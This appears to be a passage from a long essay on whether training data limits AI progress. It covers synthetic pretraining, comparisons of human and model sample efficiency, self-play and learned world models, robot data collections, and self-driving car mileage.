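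Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced the main effect with a 400-million-parameter model and got a 5.4% improvement. They then changed the range of the random numbers used to initialize the model's token weights. This improved the model trained without automata by 9.0%, and the advantage of automaton training disappeared. They also found that resetting the training algorithm's internal state between two stages of real text makes the model worse. Earlier studies had included this reset in their comparisons, which may have made real text look worse than it was.

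With better starting weights, training on automata still helped when the model had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of real text and the automaton training used extra compute. With a billion tokens, the benefit disappeared. Stern and colleagues found that when both methods had the same total compute, repeating 100 million tokens of real text gave a lower loss than using any of that compute on automata or other artificial languages. Training on automata also didn't help an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens.

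Models also lost their skill at predicting automata soon after they started training on language. Mixing the automaton data in throughout training preserved that skill but brought no clear gain on language. Stern's team left open whether a better mixing schedule could help, but the present evidence doesn't support replacing text with automaton data.

### Extracting information and creating it

Repetition, ensembles and rewriting all start from a fixed collection of text. Processing data cannot add information about the thing the data describe, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. These methods can still improve a model because one ordinary training pass misses much of what the text contains, and they recover some of it. A model that writes beyond what it has learned may invent facts, as happened in many of Yang's synthetic documents.

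A model can produce material that the original text collection lacked by generating many attempts and keeping those that a grader accepts. If a model writes a thousand attempts at a proof and a proof checker accepts one, the developer gains a correct proof that may not appear in any document. Tests can be used to select computer programs in the same way. This works only where a reliable grader exists, and the fixed-text experiments above did not use one.

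Those experiments support replacing some text with compute when developers need more text of a kind they already have. A data efficiency of 5 would be valuable, but if training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as they have historically, it would delay a shortage by only about 22 months. Combining methods might raise data efficiency further, and better algorithms might reduce the compute required. So far, the experiments that trained ensembles from scratch have used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens, and those on synthetic bootstrapped pretraining at most 50 billion. Their scores are based mainly on loss and fairly easy questions.

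The case for using rewrites to make up for missing coverage is much weaker, because even a thousand rewrites will not reliably teach a skill that the collection never shows. To teach that skill, the developer needs a record of work that uses it, or a setting in which a model can try the work and find out whether it succeeded.

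## How much people and machines need to learn the same things

People learn to talk, reason and do most jobs from far less material than any leading model is trained on. If developers could copy whatever makes this possible, a shortage of data would matter much less. A fair comparison is hard, though, because a person brings years of experience to any new lesson, and a model's training text covers far more than one person ever learns.

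### Two hundred million tokens by adulthood

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. With 15 waking hours a day, the total by age 18 is:

2,000 words × 15 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 200 million words

Patel puts a person's total at 200 million tokens (a strict conversion gives about 260 million) and compares it with training sets of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as large as the person's total, and one of 100 trillion is 500,000 times as large. His figure of "close to a million fold" fits only the top of the range, since a million-fold difference requires 200 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is 180,000 times a person's total.

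The ratio also depends on the person. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that children in talkative surroundings hear up to a million words a month, while others hear about a tenth of that. A keen reader adds roughly 10 million words a year. Qwen3's training set is about 27 trillion words, so Frank's bounds give:

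| Person | Words heard and read | Size of Qwen3's training set in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old who hears and reads a lot | 400 million | 70,000 times |
| 20-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | 900,000 times |
| 5-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 450,000 times |
| 5-year-old who hears little | 6 million | 4.5 million times |

Frank points out that even a child who hears little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. According to *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is only about 1.1 trillion words. Qwen3's training text would take more than two million years at the same monthly pace.

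These figures measure how much each learner reads rather than how much it learns. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer a wider range of questions about law, medicine and programming than any one person could, and some of the extra text goes toward that breadth. Language models also already predict the next word better than people do. For a closer comparison, researchers train a model on about as much language as a child receives and test it on something that children learn.

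### Models with a child's ration of words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The fourth round, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), kept both limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

The usual grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Among the models compared in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), the top score was 81% with 10 million words of training text and 86% with 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%. Several studies suggest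 that children process sentences as adults do by about age five, when they have heard around 50 million words.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that a few BabyLM entries do about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained its Llama models of that size on trillions of tokens, so a network evidently needs far less text than that to learn basic grammar. But the small models fall well short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. They are also weak on rarer grammar. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 50 million words did little better than guessing on tests of how to form questions, and that more text didn't help.

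The models have one advantage in the comparison, which is that the rules let them train on their text ten times. Much of that text, such as film subtitles and encyclopedia articles, is also unlike what a toddler hears, but this seems to matter little. Models of one design got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. There is evidence that children learning English benefit from speech directed at them, so Bazin and colleagues suspect that models and children learn grammar differently.

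### Evolution as earlier training

In the debate over Bio Anchors, greghb objected that a newborn's brain is already the product of a very long evolution, which could also count as training.

Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins. That is an overestimate, because the genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, and so fits into 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his rough figure for a leading one, takes up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. He concludes that evolution probably found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the measures that a brain learns to improve on. The brain's connections would then form during a person's life.

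The size of the genome limits how much knowledge people can inherit, but not how much searching evolution had to do, because a short program can be very hard to find. Cotra estimated that repeating evolution would take 10⁴¹ FLOP. The argument is therefore encouraging for AI developers only in that whatever people inherit is compact enough for someone to write down as a program. Nobody knows how long that program will take to discover.

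Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, tested how much a network can do with a small amount of built-in structure. They trained the network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, equivalent to about three months of waking life. The network receives one frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later and has to fill in the rest, which forces it to learn how things move. They then used fixed procedures to get useful answers from the network. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shift one small patch of the cup and see which other parts of the picture the network moves with it.

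Without labelled examples, this system judged which of two points was nearer with over 90% accuracy. It was also competitive with specialised systems, trained on labelled data, at following motion and outlining objects. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks. Hiding equal parts of both frames during training instead gave much worse results from the same video. This is good evidence that a better method can reduce the need for data, at least for basic vision. The system doesn't learn what anything is called, and it can't keep track of an object that has gone out of sight.

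### What children see and hear

A count of words also leaves out everything a child sees, touches and does. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much data arrives through the eyes by age four:

2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1,150 terabytes

Ten trillion tokens of text, at two bytes each, come to only 20 terabytes. But LeCun's figure for a child's visual input is probably too high. Measurements of guinea-pig eyes suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second rather than 10 bytes, and a person's two eyes see mostly the same scene. With both corrections, a child has taken in about 300 terabytes by age 12, roughly four times as much as Qwen3's training text.

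Patel's estimate is far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Epoch AI counted a second of video as about 30 tokens. At that rate, 18 years of waking sight come to about 11 billion tokens, near the bottom of Patel's range. The estimates differ so much largely because most of the raw visual signal repeats from one moment to the next. By Patel's estimate, Qwen3 still had hundreds or thousands of times as much data as a person, except at the very top of his range.

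He also argues that the amount of sensory data can't explain human intelligence, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading may also take in much less than 200 million tokens of language. Steven Byrnes makes a similar point about people who are both deaf and blind. He believes sight supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, so someone born blind misses nearly all of it. This is strong evidence that the volume of data isn't the explanation. Some sensory experience may still be essential, since a blind child can touch things, move around and find out what happens.

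Attempts to give small language models more of a child's experience have not helped much so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in the track for text and images beat the organisers' baseline models. In the next round, in 2025, the only entry in that track also did worse than the baselines. The 2025 organisers also let a larger model train a small one by correcting or scoring its writing, as a parent might respond to a child. Small models trained this way generally scored lower than those trained on plain text. Researchers may not yet know how to use pictures and conversation well.

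Learning what words refer to requires something besides text. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model could learn from about 60 hours of one child's recordings to match words with pictures. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 2,441 hours from 48 children. The new model learned to associate what people said with what the child's camera showed. When tested on 60 common objects, it chose the right picture out of four 81.6% of the time.

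That model had a large advantage over a child, because its vision came from a network already trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. When its vision was learned only from the children's video, it scored far lower, though still better than guessing. The recorded speech was about something in view in only about a tenth of the examples, and a model trained on those examples alone scored 88.8%, higher than with the full set. The researchers used Google's Gemini to pick out these examples, but a child has to notice such moments unaided, perhaps by following a parent's gaze.

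### The number of connections in the brain

The brain's size could explain only a tiny part of a 70,000-fold gap in data. Larger models learn more from each token, and Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion connections, about 20 times the number of parameters in his leading model. But under the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large model would still need about a seventh of the text.

This answer applies the law far outside the range in which anyone has tested it. With 100 trillion connections and 200 million tokens of language, a person has 500,000 connections per token. The Chinchilla rule recommends one parameter for every 20 tokens, a ratio ten million times lower. Kim and colleagues' largest models had only 140 times the recommended ratio. A connection in the brain may also be equivalent to more or less than one parameter. Under the law, size is unlikely to explain most of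 the gap, but nobody has trained a network with close to the brain's ratio of connections to tokens.

### Experienced adults and untrained networks

Many of the most dramatic comparisons are between an adult and a network that starts with random weights. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours, for instance, has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do.

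Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such experience helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They gave players no instructions. Then they changed how the game looked or responded while keeping its underlying structure the same, and had 120 new people play each version:

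| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Gravity pulls sideways | About 3 |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | About 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
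| Real objects are hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues about objects are gone | Over 20 |

In the hardest version, players moved almost at random and died about 40 times on average. Many gave up before the end, and the researchers had to raise the pay. Some said they could finish only by memorising the game.

The researchers also compared people with a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for the programs of the time. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, and the program took about 4 million. When the objects were disguised, people needed 6,500 actions and the program still needed about 4 million. Disguising the objects cut people's advantage only from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

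In the full game, removing all the object cues made people about eleven times slower. That figure understates how much experience contributes, because the players still knew what the arrow keys do, that games have goals and that things fall. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. Experience explains a large part of people's speed, but the experiment can't show whether it explains all of it.

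A fairer comparison is between an educated adult and a trained model, both learning something new. A leading model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, or use new software correctly after reading its instructions once. This is called in-context learning, because the model learns from the text in the conversation without any change to its weights. The model needs a few dozen to a few thousand tokens, about as much as a person would need.

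Models need a lot of data to acquire the ability to learn in context. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words don't do it reliably. They cite earlier work which found that the parts of a network that detect a pattern in the text and continue it develop only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times what a person takes in by adulthood, a far smaller gap than the 180,000-fold gap for Qwen3. But these parts are only the beginning of in-context learning, and a leading model's skill at it depends on much more training.

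What a model learns in context also disappears when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it. Patel argues that developers still pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for harder professional skills. An educated person can learn a new programming language without that many teachers. A student may practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. Evolution can't easily explain this part of the gap, because the model has also had an enormous head start by that stage.

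### What the gap implies about data

**Byrnes thinks a much better learning algorithm is yet to be discovered.** He guesses that something like one gaming graphics card could both train a system from scratch and run it with human ability and speed. He bases this mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and to a lesser extent on the brain's sample efficiency. He also points out that no known algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of watching videos, reading books and exploring virtual worlds. He argues that car companies would already be using such an algorithm if it existed.

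On this view, data limits current methods but is not a separate constraint on human-level AI, because ordinary experience would be enough with the missing algorithm. The view is little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that something fundamental is missing and, since nobody knows how to supply it, concludes that human-level AI is not close.

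**A 2026 post on LessWrong argues that ordinary causes explain most of the gap between how much data people and machines need.** These include people's earlier experience, their senses, the size of their brains and the lack of any commercial reason to use less data while text was plentiful. The remaining ways to learn from less data, such as practice in learned simulators and better use of existing text, mostly require more compute for each real example. If this is right, more compute can largely make up for a data shortage, and data is hardly a separate constraint.

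Dubey's experiment and in-context learning support the part of the argument about experience. The case for senses and size is weaker, given what blind people can do and the limit in the Chinchilla law. Two of the improvements the post describes as available, training on cellular automata and synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, have the limits described earlier. Extra compute has so far replaced far less data than it would need to for a model to learn from as little as a person does.

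**Patel thinks people are on a different scaling curve from current models.** If so, making these models bigger would never give them human sample efficiency, however much compute developers used. The best support comes from research on vocabulary. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), Frank found that children learn more words from each additional stretch of language than from the one before. Language models don't speed up like this, even when trained on speech directed at children.

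The video study found a similar difference. At age one, children have been awake for more hours than the model's whole video collection contains, but they recognise few of the 40 test words for which the researchers had data on children. The model learns some words from much less. In their second year, children's knowledge grows far more steeply than the model's. Frank and colleagues suggest that memory, attention, vision and social understanding may all be improving at once. If so, children learn efficiently partly because they get better at learning, and a new training method might be able to imitate that.

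If Patel is right, data is a separate constraint as long as developers use current methods, because every new skill needs its own large supply of examples or practice. He thinks these methods can still make economic sense, because a developer can spend an absurd amount on teaching a skill once and every copy of the model then has it. The constraint would matter most in jobs that keep producing problems unlike any in the training data. Patel includes software engineering in this group, and he would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

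## Experience from simulated worlds, robots and cars

A model can also learn from the results of its own actions, which nobody has to write down first, but it needs somewhere to act. For a board game, this is easy to provide because a computer can play thousands of games at once. A robot learning to fold towels needs a real arm, real towels and usually a person to watch it, and it can't practise faster than the arm moves.

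### Self-play in chess and StarCraft

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, taught a program called AlphaZero to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They gave it the rules and no human games. Its network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win. Training repeats three steps:

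1. At each turn, the program uses the rules to explore 800 possible continuations, guided by the network's estimates, and chooses a move that did well in this search.
2. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the results of the search and the outcome of the game.

A better network makes the next search stronger. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the games stay at about the right difficulty.

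| Game | Games played in training | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 |

DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person about 5,000 years without a break at an hour a game. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and later played 100 games against it without losing any. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to produce this experience by playing the training games, and only 64 to train the network.

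The rules of all three games provide an exact simulator. StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, has one too, but self-play alone wasn't enough. A player has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of them before winning or losing. DeepMind's program AlphaStar therefore began by imitating recorded human games. Many versions then played each other in a league for 14 days, and each experienced up to 200 years of play, according to *AlphaStar* (2019).

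In a second post about AlphaStar, from October 2019, DeepMind described a version that ranked above 99.8% of active players. Imitation alone had made it better than 84% of them. DeepMind thought the program would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without this start. Programs that play only themselves can also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, by switching from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. DeepMind added opponents to the league whose only purpose was to expose the main program's weaknesses.

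The published training settings imply that this league played for roughly 13,300 years in total, while the human games it learned from lasted about 18 years. Human games made up only around 0.1% of the experience, but the rest depended on them.

### Practice inside a learned simulator

Few activities have rules that a computer can run exactly. A world model is a substitute for such rules, a network that learns to predict the result of an action so that another model can practise in simulation.

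Researchers often test this method in Minecraft, a game about mining and building. The usual goal is to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to gather wood, make a pickaxe, mine stone and iron for better tools, and dig for the diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds without recordings of human play or a designed series of lessons. It needed up to 100 million steps of play, or about 58 days at the game's usual speed.

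In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a program, Dreamer 4, that didn't play the real game until it was tested. It learned from 2,541 hours of video of paid players, with a record of their mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned a world model, which predicted the next frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete any of 20 tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe. Finally, it practised in the world model, where reinforcement learning adjusted it towards actions that led to higher predicted rewards.

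In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron one 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. It received the intermediate tasks in the right order, so it didn't have to plan the route to a diamond. It still did better than Google's Gemma 3 model, which was trained to imitate the same players and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. An earlier OpenAI program, which learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video, usually got no further than making sticks.

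People playing inside the world model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. But its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

For robotics, the most useful result may be that the world model needed few records of actions. Video of people doing things is plentiful, but it rarely comes with a record of their exact movements. Hafner's team trained the model on all the video but gave it the mouse and keyboard records for only 100 hours. By two measures of picture accuracy, the model got 85% and 100% of the benefit of having all the records. It could also predict the effects of actions in the Nether and the End, two regions of the game for which it had video but no records of actions. But the model's predictions for the Nether were poor when the team left out video of that region. A world model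 can multiply the practice a developer gets from its recordings, but the recordings still have to cover the relevant places and objects.

### Two hours of Atari

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) limited its program to the equivalent of about two hours of live play on each of 26 old Atari games. The program learned a model of each game, searched through predicted moves before acting, and went back over its earlier play with its latest model to learn more from it.

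The researchers scored the program on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Its average was 2.43 and its median was 1.29, which they called superhuman. The average hides how uneven the results were:

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Score on the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
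| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The program beat the human score in 15 games and lost in 11. It did best in fast games that reward the player often. In Freeway, a chicken earns a point only when it gets across a busy road. A program that never gets across gets no reward, so its model has no rewarded outcome to plan towards. In Private Eye, a detective has to search many screens to find clues. A person can guess the goal from the pictures, as in Dubey's experiments with disguised game objects.

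Steven Byrnes objects to using such results to argue that machines learn from as little experience as people do. He says that if researchers showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the other 40 million internally, he would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million games important for understanding how it learns. He also argues that people replaying a memory are mostly not paying attention to anything else, so mental practice replaces some sensory experience rather than simply adding to it.

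Byrnes is right about the comparison with people. But he accepts that these methods help when compute is plentiful and real experience is strictly limited, which is theertinent case for a developer short of data. Imagined games take computing time, while real ones may require a robot. Training Dreamer 4's fairly small model took between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips. World models therefore weaken the case for data as a separate constraint wherever a model can learn how things behave from a modest number of recordings.

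### Who invents the tasks?

A simulator is useful only while there is something left to learn in it. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person playing Go alone, placing black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and once the player discovers this, there is nothing more to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the same board into a game that has occupied people for thousands of years.

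Leibo's team called the need to keep making new environments "the problem problem". Building them by hand is slow, like designing video games, and had become a bottleneck for research. Competition between learners can supply new challenges automatically, because each learner has to adapt as the other improves. The team thinks evolution worked this way, with each species forming part of the others' environment. But the challenges can also repeat endlessly, as in rock-paper-scissors, and playing against better chess opponents only teaches a learner chess.

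Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) proposed a research programme with three parts. In the first two, algorithms would design the networks and the way they learn. In the third, algorithms would generate the learner's environments, including the tasks, their rewards and their order. Clune called this third part the "least-studied, least-understood, and likely hardest" of the three. He argued that even someone who knew all the right tasks would have to present them in an order suited to what the learner could already do.

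If Clune is right, the data shortage is partly a problem of algorithms, because a good enough generator of training environments would end it. Researchers could also try to repeat evolution itself, if they had enough computing power to simulate the world as well as the animals. Video models can now generate scenes that respond to a user, but they are still a weak substitute for a designed task. Hafner and colleagues couldn't compare Dreamer 4 directly with Google's Genie 3 because Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and a single general-purpose "interact" button. Companies still pay people to build training environments for office work and programming.

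### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots need training records that combine what a camera sees with the commands sent to the motors, and the internet has almost none. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings. If companies kept collecting a year of data every year, Goldberg wrote, they would take 100,000 years to match the text and image collection.

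A person reading three or four words a second without sleep would get through about 11 trillion words, or 15 trillion tokens, in 100,000 years. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about that much text.

Collections of robot data have grown quickly since then. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026) that the start-up Riemann Dynamics aims to collect a million hours by the end of 2026. Xiaomi (2026) trained its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model mostly on recordings of hand-held grippers, with no robot involved. NVIDIA has a million hours of recordings of people at work and has published a tenth of them, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026).

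| Collection | Hours | Years | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's π0 | Over 10,000 | 1.1 | Robot recordings |
| NVIDIA's GR00T 1.7 | 40,000 | 4.6 | Robot demonstrations, first-person video of people, and simulation |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 107,000 | 12 | 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers and 7,200 from Xiaomi's own robots |
| Riemann-1.0 | 232,000 | 26 | Robot training data |
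| NVIDIA's Human-1M | 1,000,000 | 114 | First-person video of people, with head and hand tracking |

Measured against NVIDIA's collection, the gap has shrunk from 100,000-fold to about 900-fold. This overstates the progress, because NVIDIA recorded people and Goldberg was counting data from robots. Estimates of the total are also unreliable. 量子位 cites a figure of 500,000 hours for all the high-quality data of this kind in the world, but three months later NVIDIA alone turned out to have twice that.

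Goldberg's estimate of 100,000 years assumes that data collection never speeds up. The gap is 876 million hours, which 440,000 people could record in a year of full-time work, for $13 billion in wages at $15 an hour. Companies could afford that if they were confident it would produce a useful robot. Making the recordings varied enough would be much harder, since another thousand hours of folding towels in the same room adds little.

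Nobody knows whether a robot needs that much data. The estimate treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of movement. A robot model can also start from a network that has already learned what a towel is from text and images, so it may need far less data about movement.

### Does more robot data help?

The best recent evidence comes from Xiaomi, whose researchers found that the error in their model's predicted movements fell steadily as they added recordings and made the model larger. This resembles the scaling laws for text and suggests that data was still limiting the model. But the error measures how closely the predicted movements match recorded ones. A robot can match them closely on average and still drop a cup, and a small average improvement may not make it much more likely to finish a long task.

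Scale AI, which sells training data, thinks a large volume of data won't be enough by itself. In *FineART* (Choghari, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), it released 40,543 recorded attempts at tasks. Most open collections label only the whole task, such as "unpack the box". *FineART* also labels each step, such as cutting the tape, unfolding the flaps and taking out the contents. The claim that careful labelling matters is plausible for tasks where one missed step ruins everything after it, though the company has an obvious interest in making it.

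General-purpose robots are not yet in ordinary use. Goldberg wrote in August 2025 that they didn't exist. A year later, 量子位 reported that robot demos were becoming visibly smoother but that robots still hadn't properly entered homes and factories. Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that even millions of hours of demonstrations haven't enabled robots to do complex, open-ended work.

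### Simulated objects and real ones

Simulation could supply any number of hours of experience, and it already works well for some robots. Goldberg says developers can use simulated data to train drones to fly and robot dogs to walk down stairs or even do backflips. Simulation works badly for teaching robots to handle objects. A program that learns to pick up a glass in a simulator may drop a real one.

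The difference is in the contact between hand and object. When a gripper closes on something, the result depends on where the surfaces touch, how they bend and how much friction they produce. Tiny surface irregularities change the friction and are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass of water. A simulation may look completely realistic and still get the contact wrong.

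More compute alone doesn't solve the problem, because a simulator with the wrong friction produces wrong experience however fast it runs. Handling objects also takes a lot of practice. Wang and colleagues mention a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of different shapes in a robot hand. Physical handling is therefore the clearest case, for now, of experience being a separate constraint. A learned world model might eventually capture contact better than hand-written physics. Hafner's team also trained Dreamer 4's world model on robot recordings, and people could steer the imagined robot to lift objects and flip a bowl. The team didn't test whether a robot trained inside that model could flip a real bowl.

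### Video of people at work

Many people post videos of themselves handling objects. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. That looks too low, since the upload rate used earlier to check Epoch AI's inventory, a trillion seconds a year, would add nearly that much every year. Video is plentiful, but a flat picture doesn't give the exact position of each finger in three dimensions, and current methods for estimating it are too inaccurate for a robot to learn from reliably.

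NVIDIA's recordings avoid part of this problem because they track the head and hands during filming. A developer can convert a person's hand movements into a path for a robot's gripper. As O'Shei points out, the recordings still don't include what the person felt, how much force a robot's joints would need, or what its motors can do. He estimates that collecting the same number of hours by remotely controlling robots would take decades.

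Hand-held grippers record how a gripper moves in a real kitchen or workshop without the expense of a robot. Xiaomi collected such data in more than 1,700 settings and used another AI model to describe what happens in each clip. It trained its own model first on this data, then on a smaller collection that included its robot recordings. If most of the learning can happen in the first stage, robot time will no longer be the main cost. Dreamer 4's result with 100 hours of action records also suggests this is possible, though controls vary between robots and are the same in every Minecraft video.

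### Data from other robots

Laboratories can also pool their data. According to 量子位, Google DeepMind worked with more than 20 institutions to collect over a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot. Pooling makes the data more varied, because each laboratory has its own rooms, objects and tasks.

A robot can't directly use a recording from another robot with longer arms or a different number of fingers. The recording contains general information, such as that a drawer opens outwards, and motor commands that apply only to the original robot. A model has to learn to separate the two. The size of the shared collection doesn't show how well models do this. Researchers could measure it by training a model for one robot with and without the other robots' data and comparing how often each version succeeds.

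### Robots that learn on the job

Goldberg prefers to put robots to work and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, makes machines that have collected 200,000 hours of data while sorting 100 million parcels, according to a talk announcement from MIT LIDS. That is about 23 years of data, far more than the one-year collection Goldberg used for his estimate, but it covers a narrow range of work. Ambi used the data to teach its machines the related skill of stacking parcels.

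This data costs little extra because customers already pay for the sorting. It also includes the robot's real mistakes, which demonstrations by careful experts often lack. However, a robot has to be good enough for commercial work before it can collect data this way. Most factory robots repeat the same weld or spray the same part, so their recordings contain little new information. Goldberg therefore expects companies to start with one job and expand gradually into similar ones.

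Public data of this kind is scarce. In September 2026 a Chinese company, Boden AI, released recordings of real robots learning by trial and error while people stepped in to correct them. The recordings total only 82 hours, according to the car-industry news site Gasgoo (2026).

### Cars have the data that other robots lack

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because their makers have recorded driving on an enormous scale. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. Patel compares this with a teenager's 20 hours of practice, with and without the 16 years of experience before it. At an average of 25 miles an hour and with 15 waking hours a day, the figures are:

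| Company | Hours driven | Compared with 20 hours of lessons | Compared with 16 years of waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 8 million | 400,000 times | 90 times |
| Tesla | 400 million | 20 million times | 4,600 times |

Patel puts the difference at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, even with the 16 years included. That is right for Tesla's total but too high for Waymo's real miles.

These mileages are also upper limits on how much driving the cars needed to learn from. Waymo's cars drove many of those miles when they were already carrying passengers without a driver, and Tesla may not train on all of its customers' driving. But both companies also use simulated driving. Waymo trains in a world model based on Genie 3, which generates matching camera and laser-scanner readings, and has used it for billions of simulated miles. Tesla uses a world model learned from its customers' video. Both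 companies have plenty of recorded and simulated driving, yet Waymo still has people who guide its cars remotely in unfamiliar situations.

One explanation for why the companies need so much data is that the computer in the car is too small, and a small model learns less from each mile. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. A data-centre machine that runs a leading language model may have 70 times as much memory, and the brain has about 3,000 times as many connections as the car could hold parameters. On this view, better software can improve the car only up to a limit set by its hardware.

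The Chinchilla law makes this more plausible. When its two exponents are equal, model size and data are interchangeable in the formula. A model a sixth of the best size would need 420 times the usual data to reach the same loss, and one smaller than about a seventh could never reach it. A model that is too small could therefore train on almost any amount of driving data without reaching that loss. But researchers fitted the law to text, and nobody has published an equivalent for driving that shows where the models Tesla's computer can run fall on the curve.

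Byrnes doesn't accept the hardware explanation and still thinks the missing piece is a better algorithm. The person who proposed it gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied real driving, which is still nearly 900 times as long as a learner's 20 hours. A company could test the hardware explanation by training a far larger model on the same recordings and putting enough chips in a test car to run it. If the remaining errors mostly disappeared, the small computer was causing them.

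### Hands, sensors, algorithms or data

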